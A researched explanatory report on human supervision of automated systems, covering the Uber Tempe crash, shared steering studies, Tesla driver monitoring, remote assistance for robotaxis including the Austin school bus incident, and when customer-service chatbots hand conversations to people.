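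Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to intervene, but the system did not tell the operator that it had begun. If the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the operator most in the situations its software could not manage, and the alert came too late for anyone to act on it.

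Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber set both to switch off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In simulations that assumed perfectly working sensors, Volvo found that its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a test track, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

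### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records contradicted this, and a video service's records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and took place without incident on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

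About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the driver took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a warning, but without one she failed to spot a hazard on a route she had already completed 73 times in automated mode.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert calls this ranking surprising, because the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation.

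The criticism is partly right. The operator chose to stream a programme, which broke a clear rule and goes well beyond a mind wandering after 20 minutes. But Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would do this. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, though it rarely checked the cabin videos. There is no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos. In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. That employee recorded unusual events and could have seen both the road and the operator's phone.

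Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She does not quite fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Yet the court focused only on her, even though other decisions had made her failure likely. By contrast, a Florida jury in 2025 held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in which the driver had also been distracted.

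### Sharing the wheel in a simulator

Uber's operator did not have to use her hands until something went wrong. An alternative is to make the driver keep steering alongside the automation. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, Ashwin George and colleagues at Delft compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation, using 24 drivers and a simulated car.

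In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel at once. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and can continuously resist or follow it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering completely as soon as the driver applies more than a slight force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

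The drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and held a wheel that reproduced these forces. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. Each person drove once manually and then four times in each automated mode, and each drive lasted under two minutes. In every automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning.

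Drivers reacted considerably faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist and used less force in their strongest correction. The modes did not clearly differ in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation steered against each other. Drivers tended to report more control and better cooperation under shared control, though the researchers treated those comparisons as exploratory.

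The difference in reaction time is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the researchers measured it differently in the two conditions. Under shared control they recorded when the driver first applied force against the automation, and under traded control they recorded when the driver gained authority. A driver who is already holding the wheel and pushing a little will tend to appear faster on the first measure.

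Asking drivers how much control they feel may not be a reliable way to judge how much they have. The study confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when they and the car were pushing against each other. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge.

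Drivers also rated themselves as highly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them before the drive that the car might make mistakes and that they had to intervene. This was apparently enough to make them accept responsibility, even when the system might have limited their ability to fulfil it. A manufacturer's warning screen could likewise make drivers feel responsible without helping them supervise the car better.

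All the drivers were between 23 and 36 and came from the university's student and research community. They could not brake, faced no real danger and knew to expect failures. Every automated drive included a failure, so they had little chance to become complacent. The study therefore shows that shared steering can help people who are already alert, but it does not show whether shared steering keeps them alert after six uneventful months.

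### What Tesla drivers describe

Interviews with owners can cover months of ordinary use, although they depend on what people remember and admit. Delft researchers analysed 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with people who used two Level 2 Tesla systems. Autopilot mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from other traffic. Full Self-Driving, which Tesla then called a beta version, also handles junctions and city streets. Tesla warned users of the beta that "it may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

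In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched 99 of the transcripts for passages in which drivers linked safety or trust to accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane. They applied the tracking condition by judging whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had failed to do so in all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe.

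Some drivers in that last group felt safe because they had learned a particular weakness of the car and were ready for it. One kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden, unnecessary braking. Another braked whenever the car was slow to respond to a stop sign. These drivers' confidence rested partly on their own skill. Others felt safe because they believed the car made better decisions than they did. One saw it move into a lane that did not look faster, realized ten seconds later that it was, and concluded that this had happened too often to be a coincidence.

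That second kind of confidence may be justified for choosing lanes, but it is dangerous if drivers extend it to the car's judgement of hazards. Survey questions that covered only whether drivers felt safe would not separate the two groups. Drivers also described benefits, such as less tiring traffic jams and more attention for threats further down the road. If they use their spare attention that way, automation could make them better supervisors.

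In the later study, Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to the interviews. Tracking failed for reasons including the technology's limits, bad weather and poor road markings. Tracing depended on whether drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which of the two systems they were using. The same owner could therefore supervise responsibly with one system but poorly with the other.

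The researchers recruited most of their participants through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had admitted people to the beta partly based on their driving-safety scores. These drivers were probably more enthusiastic than average, and may have been more careful. The researchers counted passages rather than drivers or miles, so the counts can't show how often either system made a mistake.

### Keeping the driver attentive

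Carmakers have two main ways to check whether a driver is supervising. A sensor in the steering column can detect the small twisting force of hands on the wheel, or a camera can track the driver's head and eyes. The steering sensor is cheap and works in the dark, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, though it cannot show whether a driver looking at the road has understood what is there.

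After investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. It also put a second employee back in the car and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a mandatory break after two. The NTSB said that the camera and the second employee began to address the company's failures of oversight.

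Private drivers have no supervisor and no colleague in the passenger seat, so their cars have to rely on warnings. These can escalate from a message on the screen to loud alarms, and then to slowing the car or temporarily locking the driver out of the system. Stronger warnings are harder to ignore, but they also make false alarms more annoying, which gives drivers a motive to defeat the monitoring.

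Some Tesla owners have evaded driver monitoring by covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wearing sunglasses. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report, summarises an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Such videos cannot show how common the behaviour is, and some may be staged. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, objected to a message in some cars that responds to signs of drowsiness by telling the driver to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. A tired driver could read this as advice to switch the system on.

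Shared steering deals with inattention more directly, because the driver always has something to do. But it has both commercial and technical weaknesses. People pay for hands-free driving largely because they want to do less, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports that some drivers disliked being pushed into moves they had not chosen, and that these drivers felt less responsible for the result.

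Designers can also restrict where and how fast a system works. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and lowered its maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph (40 km/h). Lower speeds give an inattentive driver more time to react and make a collision less severe. In a car sold to the public, the software has to enforce the restriction, because Level 2 otherwise leaves the driver to judge whether the road is suitable.

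The Tempe evidence best supports independent emergency braking, which works underneath the automated system and does not depend on the driver's attention. It can correct some mistakes that both the system and its supervisor miss. After the crash, Uber solved the radar and braking conflicts and left Volvo's protection switched on. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking, though only at 25 mph.

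### What federal investigators have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can order recalls, has two large investigations into Full Self-Driving. One, on poor visibility, began in October 2024 after four crashes and initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one fatal.

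That investigation concerns whether a Tesla detects when glare, dust or something else in the air is impairing its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver properly. Without a warning, a driver who has an excellent view of the road may not realise that the cameras are impaired.

The other investigation concerns traffic violations and began in October 2025. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that NHTSA was examining 58 reports involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Six reports described cars that ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. These are the most serious form of the stop-sign problem, because the driver has to decide within a second or two that the car is not going to stop. Neither investigation has yet found the system defective.

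Individual crashes are hard to interpret even when investigators can interview the driver. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that it was active. In another case, NTSB investigators confirmed from the data that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving before a fatal crash, as Campbell reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Even if the system was on during a journey, it may not have been driving when the car crashed.

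Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved motorways and monitors the driver with a camera, has also been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation to cover about 129,000 Mustang Mach-E cars, after BlueCruise cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed at night. Suryana and colleagues mention both BlueCruise and Autopilot as systems involved in fatal collisions where neither the car nor the driver responded adequately to visible obstacles. Ford had already adopted two of the usual remedies, a camera and a restriction to certain roads, so these do not prevent every such crash.

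None of this shows that supervised automation is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because investigators don't record the journeys on which a system prevented a crash. Tesla executives have claimed that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two serious faults in that figure. Tesla counts only those of its own crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compares them with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. It also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

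A fair test would compare similar Teslas on similar roads, with and without the system, and count the same kinds of crash in both groups. Two US senators asked NHTSA in June 2026 whether it had requested the data behind Tesla's claim. Until an independent party makes that comparison, how safe the driver and car are together remains unknown, although it is well established that drivers are a weak backup.

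### Not asking the driver to supervise

Drivers of a Level 3 car don't have to watch the road constantly, but Bainbridge's problem remains, because they have to take over with little practice and in a situation the car cannot handle. Because they may have been looking away, the warning also has to give them enough time to understand what is happening on the road.

The best-known Level 3 systems on sale operate within narrow limits. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot works on motorways at up to 95 km/h and BMW's Personal Pilot at up to 60 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels about 260 metres at 95 km/h and 170 metres at 60 km/h, compared with 360 metres at 130 km/h. BMW is withdrawing its system and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to follow, so most buyers who want more automation will still have to watch the road.

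## What do remote staff decide for driverless cars?

Remote assistants who advise Level 4 cars do not watch the road continuously, so fading attention is less of a problem for them than for a Level 2 driver. Their work is difficult because they join each situation partway through and have only seconds to understand it.

### One request, step by step

Much of what the public knows about remote staff's work comes from letters from seven companies to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likens the staff who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its assistants take questions from one car and then another, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

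Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van stopped in its lane, and the car's software cannot determine whether the van is waiting in traffic or its driver is delivering a parcel. The car sends a request, which Waymo's system assigns to an available remote assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras.

While it waits for a reply, the car still controls the driving and keeps working on the problem. If the van moves off, the car no longer needs an answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an assistant replies.

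If the van doesn't move, the assistant might report that it is parked or propose a path around it. On average, an answer arrives within seconds of the request. The car checks the proposal against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a video Waymo released, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and set off only when the road was clear.

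Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's cars stop and send a plan to the assistant, who can approve it or replace it, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that the company doesn't allow the car to make by itself. In both designs, the human is in the loop when the car waits for approval. Waymo's assistants sometimes give only a second opinion, because the cars also send questions when they could confidently continue without an answer.

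Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself. The girl reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo does not rely on assistants to avoid collisions, since nobody could answer a request in time.

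### When staff can move the car themselves

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars on public roads. Tesla's letter to Markey describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. The employee can take over only at 2 mph or less, and only if the car's software grants access. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Without taking over the driving, staff can also move the car slightly forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination.

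Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the hard shoulder. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but it is closer to remote driving than answering a question, because the employee tells the car to make a particular movement.

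A car stopped across a fire station's exit is dangerous, and an employee who can drive it remotely might clear it within a minute. But safety then depends on what the employee can see and how quickly the network carries their commands. Remote driving also creates a function that an intruder could try to misuse. Aurora told Markey that its lorries have no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor outsiders can drive them remotely.

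### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' answers, including some from later correspondence. The answers differ most on where staff work and how long a message takes to travel between car and assistant.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
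| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Philippine licence for staff there | Typically 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
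| Zoox | United States | US | 333 milliseconds at worst |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Markey's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that its requests per mile had fallen over time, but that the exact figures were trade secrets and the raw number would be a poor measure of how well the cars drive. May Mobility said that companies measure interventions differently, so comparing them could mislead people.

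Waymo's second point is reasonable. A car that requests confirmation when it doesn't need it will make more requests than one that requests help only when stuck, and it may be safer. But Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan. That figure would help distinguish the two cases, and Waymo withheld it too.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but we can't tell from the share whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

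Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using assistants who have no US driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. It reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team based entirely in the United States. A licence is a fairly weak test of whether someone can interpret a camera image of an American street, but it is at least evidence from outside the company that they know the rules.

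### How much does delay matter?

A delay can be dangerous or harmless depending on what the car is doing while it waits. In half a second, the worst delay May Mobility reported, a car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph, and not at all if it has stopped.

Delay matters most for remote driving, because it occurs twice. The employee sees where the car was a moment ago, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. With Motional's figures of 300 and 80 milliseconds for these delays, a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 metres, plus the distance it covered while the employee reacted. Motional does not drive its cars remotely. Tesla does, but it gave Markey no figures. It said that its system checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

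For remote assistance, the office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous delay. It objects that Waymo's messages take two-thirds longer to travel to or from its overseas staff than its American staff. The difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. The remote assistant's thinking time usually adds more delay. If the assistant spends five seconds looking and answering, the car could travel another 67 metres.

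The companies reply that old information is safe because the car checks any advice before acting on it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This is convincing when the car's sensors can detect the conflict. For example, if a pedestrian steps into a suggested path, the car can detect them and wait.

If nobody answers, Aurora's lorries are designed to pull off the road safely, and Waymo's cars to carry on until they find somewhere suitable to stop. Markey's office takes such stops as evidence that the cars rely on people, but a car that can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself relies on them to finish its journey rather than to keep it safe. A wrong answer from a person is a more serious concern than no answer.

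### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier between opposing traffic. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs. Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction on such a road to wait.

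The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind the Waymo car did the same, bringing the total to six, and there were no crashes.

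Some news reports describe the incident differently. For example, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the car behind the bus, but the NTSB found that the car was travelling in the opposite direction.

The car had stopped correctly, and remote assistance then led it to break the law. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot be the cause, because the assistant was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain the mistake if the bus's signals were already on when the car stopped.

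Waymo's cars can reject advice, but that did not prevent this mistake. When an assistant suggests a path, the car can check it for obstacles. Here the car had requested a fact that its software could not determine with confidence, so it had much less basis for overruling the answer, and the road ahead may well have been clear. Waymo's software had formal authority over whether to move, but in practice the assistant's one-word answer seems to have determined what the car did.

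A safer design would take into account that one error is more dangerous than the other. If the assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car loses a minute waiting for an ordinary bus, whereas if the assistant wrongly answers "No", the car may drive past children who are crossing the road. The car could therefore require a second assistant to confirm a "No", or wait until the bus moves away.

Waymo judges its remote assistants on accuracy and speed. It told Markey that it immediately decertifies anyone who makes a mistake and retrains them before they return to work. Retraining may improve that person's answers, but the next assistant will still face the same question and the same pressure to reply quickly. Unless the design changes, the assistant risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

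Waymo's software could also make this kind of mistake by itself. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arms. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had received new software by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December 2025, a month before the Austin case.

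### Why the incident counts differ

NHTSA began its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Since then, officials and journalists have published several different counts of similar incidents.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 19 | Incidents in Austin that the school district listed in a letter of 20 November 2025 |
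| 20 | Citations in Austin by 1 December 2025 |
| At least 24 | Violations in Austin by January 2026 |
| 6 | Cases that Atlanta's public schools recorded |
| 8 | Austin citations in NHTSA's filing of November 2026 |

The first three counts are running totals for the same city. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited the 19 incidents when she asked Waymo whether it would stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) counts 20 and says that, according to the district, Waymo refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counts 24. News reports such as CNA's *US opens new probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) still gave the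 total as 19 a year after the district's letter.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed a defect. The query covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency listed eight Austin citations but kept the total number of incidents confidential. NHTSA disclosed that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

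That majority does not match the public figures for Austin. The district had recorded 19 incidents by 20 November, and the total rose by only about five by January. NHTSA may have counted later incidents that are not public, or left out some earlier ones. The agency does not explain the difference in its filing, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate how often the updated cars failed.

There is other evidence that the update did not solve the problem. The district's police chief described a video from 1 December 2025 in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). Waymo says it has since improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and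 a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. The recall query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not found that the update failed.

Human drivers also pass school buses, as five other vehicles did on East Oltorf Street. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that Waymo's cars perform better. He may be right, but to test the claim we would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. A pause during school hours would still have been a simple form of human control, because it does not depend on a car or an assistant recognising the signals.

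### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, far too many to watch at once. Waymo does not assign cars to particular assistants, so it is hard to judge from the ratio alone whether 70 people are enough. That depends on how often the cars send requests and how long assistants take to answer each one.

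Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long each request takes, so both figures here are invented. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each makes one request an hour, and each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds. That adds up to 25 hours of work every hour, which would keep 25 assistants busy, so 70 would be comfortably enough.

If each car makes four requests an hour, the work requires 100 people. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 12,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by one request every second. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

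The limit in this example is 2.8 requests per car per hour. In practice, delays would begin below that rate, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals and not every assistant is certified to answer every request. Cars that resolve their own requests would shorten the queue, though. A company can have spare staff for months and still be overwhelmed if something causes many cars to send requests at once.

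Zoox monitors how busy its remote assistants are. Rather than have them hurry through the queue and risk more wrong answers, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Reducing the number of robotaxis limits the fleet to what the staff can support, but only if the company acts before the cars are stuck.

Companies also differ in how they protect staff from tiredness. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters do not show whether either arrangement leads to fewer mistakes.

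### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. However, the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that this was correct.

In a blog post after the blackout, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a burst and created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting at junctions for answers. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that Waymo suspended its service, that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

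The queue calculation assumed that cars send requests independently of each other. A blackout breaks that assumption, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem within minutes. A blackout can also slow traffic and overload mobile networks. Stopping is usually a safe response for one car, but many stopped cars can block a city's streets.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively and ask for confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would have been expensive, and most would have been idle on an ordinary day.

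This was a sensible change for dead traffic lights, because the correct rule is the same at most of them. It also moved decisions from the assistants to the people who write the cars' rules. One well-informed manager who tells every car in the affected area how to treat dead signals can achieve more than 70 assistants can by answering the same question thousands of times. But a mistake in that instruction would affect the whole fleet, so somebody still has to watch the results and be able to withdraw the instruction.

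### A safeguard or a hidden dependence?

The companies present remote assistance as an extra safeguard. They argue that their cars can drive and stop safely without it, and that a person only adds context when a situation is unusual. Markey's office believes the companies have not fully disclosed how much the cars depend on remote assistants, and it cites the Austin case as evidence that assistants have real power over the cars.

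In a 2023 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, described a practical problem with this dependence. She agreed that stopping when uncertain is an important safety feature, but wrote that stopped cars can block roads and emergency vehicles. One of her examples was a traffic jam involving about 20 cars that had lost contact with the remote centre run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo.

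Both sides are partly right because a remote assistant can fail in two ways. If no answer comes, a well-designed car stops, and the main result is usually delay and congestion. The companies' assurances mostly concern this case. If the answer is wrong, the car may do something it would not have done alone, as in Austin. Remote assistance then affects the car's safety, even though nobody outside the car touched the steering or brakes.

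In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and reviewed its training and procedures. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its staff assist the cars rather than drive them, and that the company follows the AVSC's recommended practice. To judge how well remote assistance works, regulators would also need to know how often assistants answer wrongly and how often the cars catch those mistakes. Waymo's logs of every interaction could supply much of that evidence, but the company declined to give Markey details of any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part.

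## When should a chatbot hand a conversation to a person?

A customer-service chatbot should hand over a conversation when a person is likely to prevent enough harm to justify their time. It should do so early, because support agents find it harder to help a customer whom the chatbot has already frustrated. In practice, chatbots are bad at detecting their own mistakes, and companies can save money when customers give up.

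### What triggers a handoff

The simplest trigger for a transfer is a customer's request, such as typing "agent". Other triggers require the software to detect a problem, such as low confidence in its answer, a customer asking the same thing three times, or a topic the company reserves for staff. Conversations in which somebody may be in danger need separate rules.

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, tested a chatbot with two monitoring programs in August 2024, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. One program checked for requests beyond the chatbot's abilities, and the other checked for frustration in the customer's wording. Either program could transfer the chat to its assigned worker, who could also take over without an alert. The worker was on the loop until the transfer, then handled the rest of the chat.

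*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as a handoff if it transfers the customer to a person or opens a ticket that a specialist will handle. Giving out a phone number or a link to a help page does not count. This distinction is sensible because a customer who has to ring a number usually has to start again.

### What the agent receives

One Taobao customer paid 653 yuan and received a refund of only 598. The chatbot checked the refund and replied that there was no problem. A worker then took over, confirmed the order number, found a service fee the customer had not included in the claim, and refunded that too.

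To do this quickly, an agent needs the messages, the order record and a note of anything the chatbot has tried or promised. The agent should also be able to open the full conversation, because a chatbot's summary can omit details like the kettle's sparks.

If no staff are free, the customer can wait in a queue, or the chatbot can open a ticket for a later reply or carry on alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a queue with a fixed capacity. Once the queue is full, the chatbot has to answer however unsure it is. Answering anyway is a bad fallback for a decision the company reserves for staff. A ticket with an honest estimate of the delay is safer if the problem can wait. A fault on a retailer's website can send thousands of customers to the queue at once, much as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars.

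### What companies reserve for staff

Companies commonly reserve complaints, exceptions to policy, and refunds above a limit for human staff. The refund limit caps the cost of a single mistake and reduces losses from fraud, because wording that tricks a chatbot once may work thousands of times before anyone notices. Complaints are often about the chatbot's own answer or the policy behind it, and the chatbot has no authority to change that policy.

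An exception requires someone to decide that a rule should not apply, for example because the customer missed the return deadline while in hospital. An employee can make that decision for one customer, but a chatbot that accepted the same explanation from everybody would in effect have changed the policy.

Taobao let its chatbot handle only standardised problems, which made up about 6% of chats in the experiment. Payment questions were 7% of all chats but 73% of those the chatbot finished alone. After-sales problems, such as returns and repairs, were 47% of all chats but only 3% of the chats it finished alone.

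### When is a person worth the cost?

Suppose that for a certain type of question the chatbot is wrong in 8% of cases and staff in 3%, and that an agent costs 7 dollars per conversation. These figures are invented. If an error costs C dollars, leaving the question to the chatbot costs 0.08C on average, while handing it over costs 0.03C + 7. Handing over is cheaper when

(0.08 − 0.03) × C > 7.

A chatbot should hand a conversation to a person when the fall in the probability of an error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the person. If an error costs 120 dollars, a handoff saves 6 dollars on average and costs 7, so the chatbot should answer. If an error costs 500 dollars, the handoff saves 25 dollars on average and still costs 7, so the chatbot should hand over. The two options cost the same when an error costs 140 dollars. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the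 same rule in a general form that covers human experts and other models.

The staff's error rate matters as much as the chatbot's. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always answer correctly. Under that assumption, a handoff would seem to save $9.60 on the $120 error, so the company would pay for a person who was not worth the cost.

Each handoff also makes other customers wait longer, and Saketos and colleagues include this delay in their rule. If a handoff at a busy hour causes 4 dollars' worth of waiting, its total cost rises to 11 dollars, and the break-even point rises from 140 to 220 dollars. An error costing 200 dollars would then justify a handoff at a quiet hour but not at a busy one.

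The cost of an error also varies between conversations of the same type, as with the kettle that gave off sparks.

### Does the chatbot know when it is wrong?

To apply the rule to a particular conversation, the company needs the probability that the chatbot's answer is wrong. It could get this from the model's stated confidence if that confidence is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

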